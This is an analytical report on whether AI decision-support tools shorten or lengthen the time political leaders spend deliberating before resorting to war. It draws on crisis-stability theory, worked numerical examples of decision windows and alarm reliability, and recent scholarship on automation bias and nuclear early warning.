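# Does AI decision support shorten the time leaders take before going to war?

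## The decision to go to war and where AI enters it

Decision-support systems are software that gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have used them in some form since the 1970s, and many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI), mainly so that staffs can work faster. Most public argument about these systems is about how armies fight, and less of it is about the resort to force, a state's decision to begin using armed force against another. If AI lets analysts and planners finish in minutes what used to take days, do political leaders get less time to think before they start a war, more time, or about the same?

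Commanders present speed as a clear benefit. In March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools had cut work that took hours and sometimes days to seconds, so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react", DefenseScoop reported. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier US Army demonstration in which 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Both examples concern the choice of targets and don't show how any government came to start a war. Critics nonetheless see a general preference for speed taking hold. *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a September 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes this complaint in its title.

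The dispute persists because faster staff work does not determine how leaders use the time it saves. They may spend it thinking or act sooner, or they may find that the other side has sped up as well.

### Who takes part, and in what order

The head of government usually makes the final decision to go to war, most often after a cabinet or national security council has debated it. Military chiefs bring plans, intelligence agencies bring estimates of the threat, and diplomats bring their reading of the adversary and of allies. A few decisions belong to one person, such as the US president, who has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Some countries also involve the legislature. In Britain, most deployments since the 2003 invasion of Iraq have had parliament's prior approval, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*, but ministers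 sent military assets to Mali in 2013 and struck Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018 without a vote. For Mali, they cited an emergency request, among other reasons, which shows that a government can skip a time-consuming step by saying time is short.

How these bodies connect matters as much as who sits on them. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025) reviews a book by the political scientist Tyler Jost, who classified the national security institutions of 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. Jost calls a system integrated when defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials deliberate together and can check one another's advice. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader without seeing what the others have said. In a fragmented system, the leader shuts the officials out. Jost finds that leaders with integrated systems more often get what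 they want from international crises. His American example of integration is Dwight Eisenhower's National Security Council, which he contrasts with Lyndon Johnson's informal Tuesday lunches, where a small circle discussed Vietnam.

Jost studies the quality of decisions, but Mastro objects that leaders in a crisis also have to decide quickly, and that nobody has established which kind of bureaucracy pulls information together fastest or how much information is enough. So even without AI, scholars lack a good account of what makes a government quick or slow to decide. Personal factors complicate the question further. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) found in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* that advisers' dispositions systematically shape foreign policy through the counsel they give. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how people treat automated advice,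 adds group psychology, education and emotion to the influences.

Deciding whether to go to war follows a rough order. It begins with a warning, such as a satellite image, an intercepted message or a radar track that suggests something is wrong. Analysts then assess what the signal means, planners draft options, leaders deliberate, and someone gives an order or decides against it. The stages overlap, and leaders often send staff back for another assessment or a different option.

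Law shapes the questions that officials have to answer. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states but makes an exception for self-defence when an armed attack occurs. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) set out what a government must therefore work out: how likely a threatened attack is or, if one has happened, who was responsible, whether force is necessary in reply and how much would be proportionate. Many states and scholars also accept force against an attack that has not yet landed. The classic test comes from an 1842 letter by Daniel Webster, then US secretary of state, which required a need to act that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". On that test, a lack of time to think is part of what makes striking first lawful. Some lawyers now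 prefer to ask whether a state has reached its last feasible window of opportunity to stop the attack, which also makes timing part of the legal test.

The decision window is the time between learning of a threat and the point when further waiting would rule out important choices. Staff time is the part of this window that analysts and planners use to prepare assessments and options for leaders. Deliberation time is the part in which leaders consider whether to use force.

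Suppose a government has 48 hours before a rival's forces are ready to attack, and its staff need 30 of them, leaving leaders 18. If software cuts staff time to 6 hours and the rival's timing doesn't change, leaders have 42 hours. But if the rival also speeds up with similar software and will be ready in 20 hours, leaders have 14, fewer than the original 18. These figures are upper limits on how long leaders take, since a leader with 42 hours may decide in two.

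### Automated self-defence and decision support

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which AI can enter this sequence. Toni Erskine, of the Australian National University, led a research project on AI and the decision to wage war from 2022 to 2025, and Steven Miller, of Harvard, convened its workshops with her.

One route is automated self-defence, in which a machine calculates and carries out a response to a threat by itself, and that response amounts to starting a war. This could happen when underwater or aerial vehicles react to each other, or when a system replies automatically to a cyber attack. Deeks and her co-authors wrote in 2018 that existing automated defences were mostly fixed systems that reacted to incoming threats and limited the damage. They thought machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written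 rules, could extend automation to systems able to launch counter-attacks. Deeks has since described a hypothetical case in which uncrewed submarines escalate to war partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot as a signal.

The other route is decision support, where software supplies predictions or recommendations and people still decide whether to fight. This report is about decision support because it is the only route where it makes sense to ask about deliberation time. When a machine responds by itself, leaders did any deliberating when they authorised the system, perhaps years before.

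The boundary between the routes can blur. Erskine and Miller worry about leaders who formally decide but in effect endorse an output that they can neither understand nor audit. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. Governments have been more willing to rule out automated decisions than to address this problem. The United States has pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that such decisions should remain under human control. A president can keep that promise and still rely heavily on AI to assess the situation before deciding.

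It is uncertain how much AI decision support already influences decisions about going to war. In 2024, Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* described AI's influence so far as limited and indirect, coming mainly through the intelligence work behind leaders' briefings. By 2026 they were calling more direct use "imminent and inevitable", citing the spread of AI into medicine, aviation and criminal justice and the pressure on states to match their rivals. These are decent reasons to expect more direct use, but they don't show that it has happened, and Erskine and Miller grant that their claim "remains speculative".

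### A gap in the rules

International rules on military AI mostly cover weapons and targeting and seldom touch the decision to start a war. Erskine and Miller call this a regulatory blind spot. For example, a UN expert group deals with lethal autonomous weapons, and the US-led political declaration of 2023 on responsible military AI, which 51 countries signed, discusses military AI in terms of weapons systems. The declaration refers to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war but does not cover when a state may start one.

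There are several possible explanations for why regulators pay less attention to AI that informs decisions to go to war than to AI in weapons. Regulators look for harm at the point where someone fires a weapon, and software that summarises intelligence for a cabinet is used many steps before that. Much of this software is also ordinary commercial technology. Finally, governments deliberate about war in secret and dislike outside limits on how they do it.

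The gap has narrowed slightly. A summit in Seoul in September 2024 produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported. It lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold of conflict among the risks of military AI, and it mentions the UN Charter. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General reported on them in June 2025. Nuclear weapons are the one area where states broadly agree that people must control the decision to use force.

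### What the software does

Intelligence fusion and option generation are the two functions that matter most for the time available to leaders. Intelligence fusion combines reports from satellites, intercepts, sensors and other sources into one assessment, and checks for inconsistencies between them. The standard definition, from the US military's Joint Directors of Laboratories and reproduced in *Information Fusion*, is associating and combining data to refine estimates of where things are and what they are, and to reach "complete and timely assessments of situations". Option generation drafts and compares possible military actions for commanders or leaders to choose from. Fusion speeds up assessment, and option generation speeds up the planning that follows.

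Decision-support software has existed for decades. Early systems ran on complex decision trees, branching rules that experts wrote by hand, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Machine learning replaced much of that handwork with training on large bodies of data. One model can now pick out vehicles in a video feed while another sorts intercepted calls, emails or social-media posts. MetaConstellation, a platform made by the US company Palantir, combines such models. Palantir says it draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors and ship-tracking signals, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and accepts questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without much scrutiny.

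Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also write. Their makers advertise them as able to draft briefings and reports and to explain a changing situation in prose. Older systems produced scores, maps and ranked lists that a specialist usually had to interpret. A minister can use a written briefing, or an answer to a typed question, without a specialist in the room, so fewer staff interpret the data for the people who decide.

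*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) sorts these uses by whose work the software takes over. Junior staff used to spot enemy vehicles in images, trained analysts found patterns in troop movements, and senior analysts set out probable scenarios, perhaps with recommended actions. The senior analysts' work bears most directly on the decision whether to fight.

Mistakes are also hardest to detect at this level. Müller and his colleagues contrast it with cryptography, where users know what they want and eventually discover failures because the enemy reads the message and acts on it. Leaders who attack because software classified a rival's troop movements as preparation for war will probably never learn whether the rival would have attacked. Each war also tends to involve a new enemy, so past wars are a weak guide. Deeks and colleagues doubted that enough accurate historical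 data existed to train predictive software for such decisions. They thought the software could still be useful if it forced officials to estimate and compare the damage from waiting too long and the damage from striking unnecessarily, which they suspected few senior officials do in any detail.

A leader may also receive more than one AI assessment. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and Erskine and Miller expect that different agencies will build their own systems and that these may give conflicting answers. Reconciling those answers takes time.

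### The answers on offer

Many scholars who study the problem fear that AI shortens deliberation. Faster analysis tempts leaders to act before the enemy can, ready-made options leave less to debate, and people defer to machines, especially when they are in a hurry.

Others expect AI to lengthen deliberation, or to improve it without making it longer. In a brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025), Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that pattern-finding software could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that an adversary may be acting out of fear, and that the leaders' own moves may have caused that fear.

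AI decision support may change little, because politics, weapons and geography determine how long leaders take to decide. A missile's flight time, the distance an army has to travel and an ally's ultimatum stay the same however quickly a staff can write a briefing. If so, AI would matter only slightly, or only in the few crises where leaders were waiting for staff work.

There is little direct evidence to decide between these answers. States seldom start wars, and they keep the deliberations secret, often for decades. No one can rerun a crisis without the software to see whether leaders would have taken longer. The case therefore rests on indirect evidence. Theories of crisis behaviour explain why time pressure might cause war but do not measure the effect. The crises of 1914 and 1962 left detailed records but involved no AI. Cold War warning computers gave false alarms to officers who had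 minutes to judge them, but few such cases are known. Experiments can isolate the effect of machine advice, but their participants are not choosing a real war, and the same is true of simulated crises, whether people or language models play the leaders. Armies now use AI systems, but most of what they disclose concerns targets rather than decisions to go to war.

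## How faster analysis and ready-made options could shorten or lengthen deliberation

Besides staff time and deliberation time, the decision window has to leave the armed forces time to carry out whatever leaders order. It therefore has three parts:

decision window = staff time + deliberation time + time to carry out the order

In a hypothetical crisis, a rival is massing forces near a border, and the government on the other side has 96 hours before it starts to lose important options. Its staff need 48 of those hours and its forces need 24 to get into position, leaving leaders 24 to deliberate. The government then buys AI software that cuts staff work to 12 hours, which gives leaders 60 hours to deliberate. Later the rival buys similar software and plans faster, which halves the 96-hour window to 48 and leaves leaders 12.

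| Hours | Window | Staff work | Carrying out the order | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 96 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| AI speeds up staff work | 96 | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| The rival speeds up too | 48 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Break-even | 60 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

Leaders end up with half the time to deliberate that they had before anyone adopted AI. Because AI saves 36 hours of staff work, the window can shrink by 36 hours, to 60, before leaders have less time than before. If the government could also get its forces into position in 12 hours instead of 24, this break-even window would fall to 48 hours, and the rival's speed-up would only cancel the time saved.

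The sum is true by definition if the three parts follow one another, but leaders also argue, telephone allies and form views while staff work. In the 96-hour crisis they can think for 72 hours however fast the staff are, and AI gives them an assessment for more of that time. Halving the window cuts the 72 hours to 24. Leaders who do their most useful thinking before the papers arrive are therefore worse off if the window shrinks at all. The 60-hour break-even applies only to leaders who can do little without the papers.

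The example also assumes that the rival still has a lot of planning left when the window opens. Governments plan attacks in secret, and the window opens only when the other side notices. If the rival's staff have finished planning by then, better planning software won't shorten the window. To halve a 96-hour window through faster planning alone, the rival must still have at least 48 hours of planning left when its forces come into view. Historians could check how realistic that is by working out how much staff work past attackers did after their victims' intelligence services had noticed something.

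At present AI mostly affects staff time. Wood and colleagues place decision support mainly in the first half of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and giving nuclear uses lower priority. So AI's direct effect is to free time, and any loss of time has to come from how rivals, officials and leaders respond, or from the use of AI in weapons.

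### How leaders could end up with less time

A government can feel hurried just by believing that its rival is faster. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, Singer (2026) points out that analysts can count ships, tanks and nuclear warheads, but have no comparable way to measure a rival's military AI. In a World Economic Forum (2018) article, a nuclear specialist at RAND, a US research organisation, said that new AI capabilities might make people expect to lose if they hesitated, which could give them "itchier trigger fingers".

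*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that governments that fear losing a fast conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision might adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons before the enemy's missiles land. They might also authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, in which case leaders would deliberate before the crisis starts. The article also gives a reason to doubt this, since leaders generally want to avoid limiting their own options. The temptation to attack a fast rival also depends on the first-strike advantage, meaning how much better a government expects to do by attacking first. Cabinet records would show whether ministers cited the rival's speed when they set their own deadline, and later research could show whether they had judged that speed correctly.

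Having options ready may also put pressure on leaders to act. This is a guess about psychology and institutions, since a leader doesn't have to use a finished plan. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, appeals to action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over doing nothing, as when goalkeepers dive for a penalty although they might do better to stay put. He fears that working through a screen full of prompts will strengthen this bias.

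*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent time scarcity, such as a missile's flight time imposes, from induced scarcity, which superiors create by expecting people to keep pace with a machine. Its example of induced scarcity comes from press reports about Israel's choice of bombing targets in Gaza. According to anonymous military sources, software raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, superiors judged officers by how many targets they produced, and some officers spent about 20 seconds on each. If those accounts are right, an organisation can hurry its own people even when the enemy has set no deadline. But a head of government has no quota and no superior, so Gaza is weak evidence about cabinets. Better evidence would be the time between leaders receiving options and giving the order. If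 ready-made options hurry leaders, that time should shrink along with the time staff take to prepare the options, even in crises where leaders had days to decide.

Leaders may also fix on the first option they see. Singer describes a documented tendency for leaders to "lock in" on early ideas that hours of argument would have exposed as bad. Amoroso and colleagues explain how this could happen with AI. People tend to stay close to whatever starting point they are given (anchoring) and to treat the information in front of them as all there is. Faster analysis could make this worse by giving leaders a complete, well-written plan before they have formed their own view.

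Leaders have always been able to fix on the first option their human staffs produce, and nobody has established that they fix more strongly on a machine's draft. An experiment could give teams of officials the same options at the same time, as rough notes for some teams and finished documents for others, and compare how many alternatives each team discussed. Varying the delivery time as well would separate the effect of speed from the effect of polish.

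AI could also reduce the number of people who see a decision coming and can object to it. When software takes over the work of analysts and planners, fewer officials handle an assessment on its way to the leader. An agency that trusts its software may also set aside less time for checking predictions, and later drop the checks because they seem redundant. Automation bias would then be built into the rules as well as present in individual officials. Rhombus Power, a consultancy that builds AI for national security, has urged the US government to reorganise processes designed around human input.

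Such changes would also make it harder to learn from mistakes. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war questioned ministers and officials and examined their advice. It concluded in 2016 that military action had not yet been a last resort, and the government then reviewed how it makes national security decisions. An inquiry can't question a machine-learning model in the same way, and even the model's developers may be unable to explain why it rated a threat as it did. A government that had rushed into war might not find out which step had gone wrong.

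These are long-run effects, and a government could avoid some of them. A leader with 60 hours can call in more dissenters than a leader with 24, and a government that already brings its defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials together might lose few dissenters. Agencies could settle part of the question by recording, before and after adopting a system, how many offices sign off an assessment, how many hours the procedure gives them and how often a dissent reaches the leader.

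*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, raises a different problem, that a warning may arrive before anyone can interpret it. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration, governments in the region could see the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether they were watching a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. Software can detect unusual activity in seconds, but judging intentions takes longer. Phua argues that responding often requires less confidence than interpreting, so leaders take precautions while they are still unsure. They raise readiness, send more surveillance aircraft and consult allies. The other side may read these steps as preparation for an attack and take precautions of its own, so that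 each government is soon reacting to the other's.

Early warning by itself gives leaders more time, because they can start deliberating sooner. Phua's argument shows that leaders lose time only if the precautions they take make the rival hurry, or commit them so far that they have less left to decide. That is plausible but unproven. Researchers could reconstruct recent stand-offs hour by hour to see whether governments took visible steps while their analysts still had low confidence, and whether the rival then sped up. Phua would have governments ask four questions before acting on an AI warning: whether others can see the response, whether they could reverse it, whether it commits them, and whether it narrows their later options.

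Weapons can shorten the time leaders have to decide, however fast their staff work. Singer says that verifying a nuclear attack and weighing a response has traditionally taken roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and that hypersonic glide weapons cut this to under 10. These weapons don't fly much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but AI helps them steer around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. Countries with infrared satellites, which can see a rocket launch, would lose less warning time than those that rely on ground radar. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, add that several new technologies both shorten decision time and produce unexpected situations, which together make misperception more likely.

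Decision support can do little to make up for lost warning time. Nuclear plans mostly name large targets that planners chose in advance, as Singer notes, so there is little planning left to speed up. Of the ways deliberation could get shorter, the loss of warning time depends least on guesses about behaviour, because defence staffs can calculate the minutes lost from a weapon's path and the position of their sensors. It applies mainly to missile attack. Where armies have to move up to a border, leaders have as long as the movement takes, which may be days or weeks.

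### How leaders could end up with more time

If the time for a decision stays the same, every hour saved on staff work is available to leaders. The best-known evidence that such savings are possible is the US Army's 20-person targeting team, whose work *What is Human in Judgment?* treats as a hundredfold saving in time. But the comparison with 2003 is of how many people did the work, and hours need not fall in the same proportion. Choosing targets is also more routine than judging whether a rival means to attack.

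Faster analysis might not give leaders more time to deliberate. Staff could use the saved hours to run more analyses before reporting, or the papers could arrive early and wait for a meeting that has not been rescheduled. Governments already hold records that would settle this, showing when an assessment was ready, when it reached the leader and when the leader first discussed it with others.

AI could also give leaders more time to deliberate by warning them earlier. Rhombus Power says that its models anticipated Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead and, about four weeks before it began, estimated the date almost to the day. Four months of warning would matter far more than saving 36 hours of staff work. But one success is weak evidence unless we know how many invasions the same models predicted that never happened. Raven Sentry, a model that a US special forces unit and Silicon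 Valley contractors developed between 2019 and 2021, reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with about 70 per cent accuracy. Insurgents attack often enough to provide data for training and testing a model, but invasions are too rare for that.

Some writers expect leaders to think better because AI will show them more possibilities. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the US defence department to use language models to understand escalation pathways, the steps by which a limited clash could grow into a larger war, but he opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues more broadly that AI's main effect on nuclear strategy will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing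 into uncertainty*, reviews several proposals of this kind, including the use of AI simulations to train leaders and their staff before a crisis. Training is the safest of these ideas because it takes no time during the crisis.

Ready-made options would lengthen deliberation and improve it if they gave leaders more distinct options to compare. But software that has learned from past cases may offer several versions of what governments have usually done. An exercise could test for this by counting the distinct options presented to leaders, including diplomacy and doing nothing, and how many of them the leaders discuss.

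Checking an AI system's warning also takes time, possibly as much as the system saved or more. Amoroso and colleagues write of an "illusion of buying time" in nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically separates launch from impact and some officials hope that AI will give leaders longer to respond by identifying missile launches faster. Officials have to verify an alarm because even a system with an excellent average record can raise a rare false one, and a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. Machine vision also makes mistakes that a person would easily avoid, and its inner workings are hard to explain.

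That argument is strong when the window lasts minutes and much weaker when it lasts days. In the 96-hour crisis, checks would have to take 36 hours to cancel the saving, and a competent staff could probably finish sooner. Checks by analysts add to staff time, but a minister who asks why the software rates an attack as likely and sends an official to find out is deliberating, probably usefully. Participants in a crisis workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment also thought that AI may slow decisions down. AI could instead speed decisions up if people skip the checks, a danger that researchers try to measure in experiments on automation bias.

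### Whether leaders would think better

A long deliberation can still be poor, and the optimistic case is that AI could improve the advice senior commanders give political leaders about what force could achieve. These commanders rely heavily on intuition, the ability to see quickly what matters, which experts develop through long practice. AI could support that intuition without replacing it. Software could rank many possible plans by terrain, weather and the forces on each side when a hurried staff might write only one. A 2023 US Army handbook says that ordering a single plan is the fastest method and should be kept for when time is very short. Software could also draw diagrams that help a commander picture an operation, and wearable sensors could alert an adviser who is too tired to think clearly. The advisers who met in the White House on 12 September 2001 were visibly short of sleep.

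This case shows that benefits are possible, but not whether they outweigh the risks. Ranking plans is one example of why that is hard to settle, because it gives leaders more choice if their staff would otherwise have written only one plan, but less if they see only the top of the list. Data on terrain, weather and force numbers help leaders judge whether an attack would work, but are much less useful for judging whether the rival intends to attack or whether the war is worth fighting.

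Renic bases his objection on this second kind of question. He considers two principles from the just war tradition, a body of thought about when states may fight. A state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should not launch a limited strike that is likely to escalate. Both seem to require estimates of probability, so they look well suited to AI. Renic admits that people have a dismal record here, since leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances and gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. But he argues that success has no common scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. Before NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011, he argues, software would surely have predicted a certain and swift victory. That would have been right about the fighting, but leaders would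 still have been unprepared for the political collapse that followed.

On Renic's view, leaders could have more time and still deliberate worse, because a precise answer to a narrow question draws attention away from what the war is for. He wants governments to leave officials room to argue about law, morality and politics. His own cases weaken the argument somewhat, because American officials fixed on body counts in Vietnam and NATO governments neglected the aftermath in Libya without modern AI. He would need to show that software makes this old habit worse. Researchers could test this by comparing the minutes of crisis meetings before and after a government adopted AI briefings, to see what share of the discussion dealt with aims and aftermath.

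Zatsepina considers what happens when two nuclear powers understand deterrence differently. Western governments usually mean threatening a response to discourage an attack. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and includes early, active steps to limit what an adversary does. In a crisis, a Western system might therefore classify a Russian move meant as restraint as preparation for an attack. Zatsepina expects AI to leave leaders less time for reflection just when they need it to catch such an error. She also expects a machine's recommendation to look authoritative, especially if it agrees with what leaders already believe. She argues that the hopeful proposals depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have.

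She concludes that more AI does not bring more stability under current conditions. That is a firm conclusion for an analysis that is conceptual, as she acknowledges, and makes no empirical claims about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. By her own account, Western analysts already misread Russian doctrine, so AI adds to the danger only if an assumption is harder to notice inside software than in an analyst's report, or if the misreading reaches leaders sooner and they act on it sooner. War-gamers could test part of this by running the same Russian moves through systems built on Western and on Russian ideas of deterrence and comparing the threat ratings.

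Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, treat the problem as one of engineering safety. They know of no AI decision-support system that governments use directly in deciding whether to go to war, so they imagine one. Some of its models monitor sensor networks for departures from peacetime patterns. Others look for anomalies in intelligence reports and news. A third set suggests strategies based on the resulting threat analysis. They identify three sources of trouble. The parts depend on each other, so one fault can spread in ways that are hard to trace. People can't easily follow how machine-learning software reaches its outputs. And AI changes and spreads too fast for safety rules to keep up, while the data behind it go out of date.

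Their most useful point about time is that data from different sensors and agencies arrive at different speeds, so an apparent picture of the present may combine several past moments. Faster processing can't fix this. If a satellite image is ten hours old, a briefing that software makes from it in one minute still shows the situation ten hours ago. The imagined system also learned about an adversary's movements from peacetime data, although leaders would need it most when the adversary had stopped behaving as it does in peacetime. Nobody could test its advice under realistic conditions before leaders had to act on it.

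Because users can't see how the system works, Assaad and Williams expect them to trust it either too much or too little. Leaders who trust it too much will decide quickly on a bad assessment, while those who trust it too little will have their staff redo the work by hand, which cancels the time saved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that people tend to overrate a new system during a period of hype and may later underrate one that has become reliable. If so, the risk of haste is greatest in the first years of use, and an experiment with a new system would poorly predict how officials will treat it ten years later. To learn whether officials take longer over decisions and catch more mistakes as they get used to the software, researchers would need to run repeated exercises with the same officials over several years, with errors planted in its output.

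## What crisis-stability theory says about time pressure

Leaders with hours to spare may still act at once if they believe waiting is dangerous. Strategists studied this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when they feared that either superpower could destroy much of the other's bomber force on the ground. They called a crisis stable if neither side could gain enough by striking first to be tempted. Their models don't include AI, and most don't represent time, but they help distinguish uses of AI that would make leaders feel hurried from those that would let them wait.

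### Fear of the other side's fear

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. In the version of the essay included in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the homeowner is about to shoot, and the homeowner, knowing this, has a reason to shoot even sooner. When a state attacks because it believes another state is about to attack, this is called pre-emption.

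Schelling found that such fear does not feed on itself between two players who calculate coolly and know the same facts, so a small risk does not grow with every round of "he thinks that I think". In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent for each, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it rises above 50 per cent for either player, the other does better by attacking, and both attack.

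Schelling did find a spiral when he changed the assumptions. In one version, people shoot from nerves, so each person's trembling makes the other tremble more. In another, calm governments rely on imperfect warning systems, and officers must choose how much evidence to require before treating a radar signal as an attack. If they require less, they catch more real attacks but also mistake more seagulls for aircraft. A government that becomes more worried will usually require less evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to require less evidence too.

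Both governments then end up worse off than if both had stayed cautious. Schelling calculated that two governments equally likely to attack on purpose, and required to have identical warning systems, would do best with none at all. They could hardly enforce a milder agreement, because it would depend on what officers would do in an emergency, which inspectors can't see. He suggested that a rich state might pay to improve its rival's warning system.

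Intelligence-fusion software involves the same choice, since someone has to decide how unusual a pattern must be before the system raises an alert. Better software can both miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms. However, Schelling warned that better warning technology could leave both sides accepting more false alarms than before. He showed this only as a mathematical possibility, but it means that a more accurate system may not make a crisis safer.

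### A reward for haste

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which is quoted at length in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026). He put most of the blame on military equipment. If each side expects to win by moving first and lose by being slow, war can start between governments that would both rather avoid it. The advantage of using weapons early matters more than the number of weapons. If one aircraft can destroy 45 on an airfield, catching the enemy's planes on the ground is a far greater advantage than having a few more planes.

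Military preparations can create their own deadline. The standard example is the railway mobilisations of July 1914. Bombers that take off after a warning also create one, because they soon run short of fuel. If their commanders call them back, they land with tired crews and are less ready, so a leader has to choose between ordering them to attack and accepting a period of weakness. Leaders face the same choice with missiles that crews must fuel shortly before launch and can't keep fuelled for long.

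A government can protect its weapons from surprise attack in two ways, and Schelling thought the difference crucial. It can plan to launch them on warning of an attack, or it can build forces that would survive one, such as submarines and missiles in hardened silos. Survivable forces give it a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If leaders depend on launch on warning, an ambiguous warning forces them to launch or risk losing their weapons. Leaders with survivable forces have time to check the warning, and their rival, knowing this, has less reason to be nervous. If both sides have such forces, they can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." Schelling had already argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that survivable forces were the best protection against accidental war.

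AI that speeds up warning improves the first approach. It gives a government that needs more time extra minutes to decide, but it may also lead that government to keep relying on fast warning instead of spending the money on submarines.

### The point at which leaders strike

Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, put the temptation into a formula. Ellsberg was an economist at RAND who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In his model a government compares three outcomes. Call the value of holding back and staying at peace H, the value of striking first F, and the value of suffering the rival's first strike S. H is better than F, and F is better than S. If leaders put the chance that the rival will attack at *q*, holding back is worth

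(1 − *q*) × H + *q* × S

and striking is worth F. Striking looks better when

*q* > (H − F) / (H − S)

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. Suppose peace is worth 0, striking first −40 and suffering a first strike −100. The threshold is 40/100, so leaders strike only if they think the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to attack. If AI helps them find the rival's missile launchers, a first strike would leave the rival fewer weapons to retaliate with. Suppose this raises the value of striking first to −20. The threshold then falls to 20 per cent, even though the rival is no more hostile and leaders still much prefer peace.

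The threshold can also fall because of something the rival buys. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to place American missiles in Europe that were slow to launch and easy to destroy. They would hardly have reduced what the Soviet Union could achieve by striking first, but they would have done great damage if the United States struck first. In the numbers above, they would leave Soviet F at −40 but lower Soviet S to, say, −160, which cuts the Soviet threshold to 25 per cent. The purchase, meant to strengthen deterrence, would have made it easier to frighten the Soviet Union into attacking. A state that buys AI to track its rival's forces could have the same effect without noticing, because the change is in the rival's payoffs.

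### What a second look is worth

The formula takes the estimate *q* as given, but in a crisis leaders revise it whenever a report comes in. Suppose they first put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. Their warning system detects 90 per cent of real attacks and raises an alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is no attack. Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a real attack, and 45 of those would trigger the alarm. Of the other 950, 95 would trigger it. So when the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is 45 out of 140, or about 32 per cent.

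Suppose leaders wait for a second system, equally reliable and independent of the first. If it detects nothing, the estimate falls back to 5 per cent, because the two reports cancel out. If it also detects an attack, the estimate rises to 81 per cent.

| What leaders know | Estimated chance of attack | If the threshold is 40% | If the threshold is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | Wait | Wait |
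| One warning | 32% | Wait | Strike |
| A warning, then a negative check | 5% | Wait | Wait |
| A warning, then a second warning | 81% | Strike | Strike |

Acting on the first warning changes the choice only if the threshold is below 32 per cent. Leaders with the 20 per cent threshold would strike at once, but in about 64 per cent of such cases the second check would have come back negative and they would have held back. By their own values, striking immediately is worth −20, while waiting for the check averages about −10 if they can still strike first afterwards.

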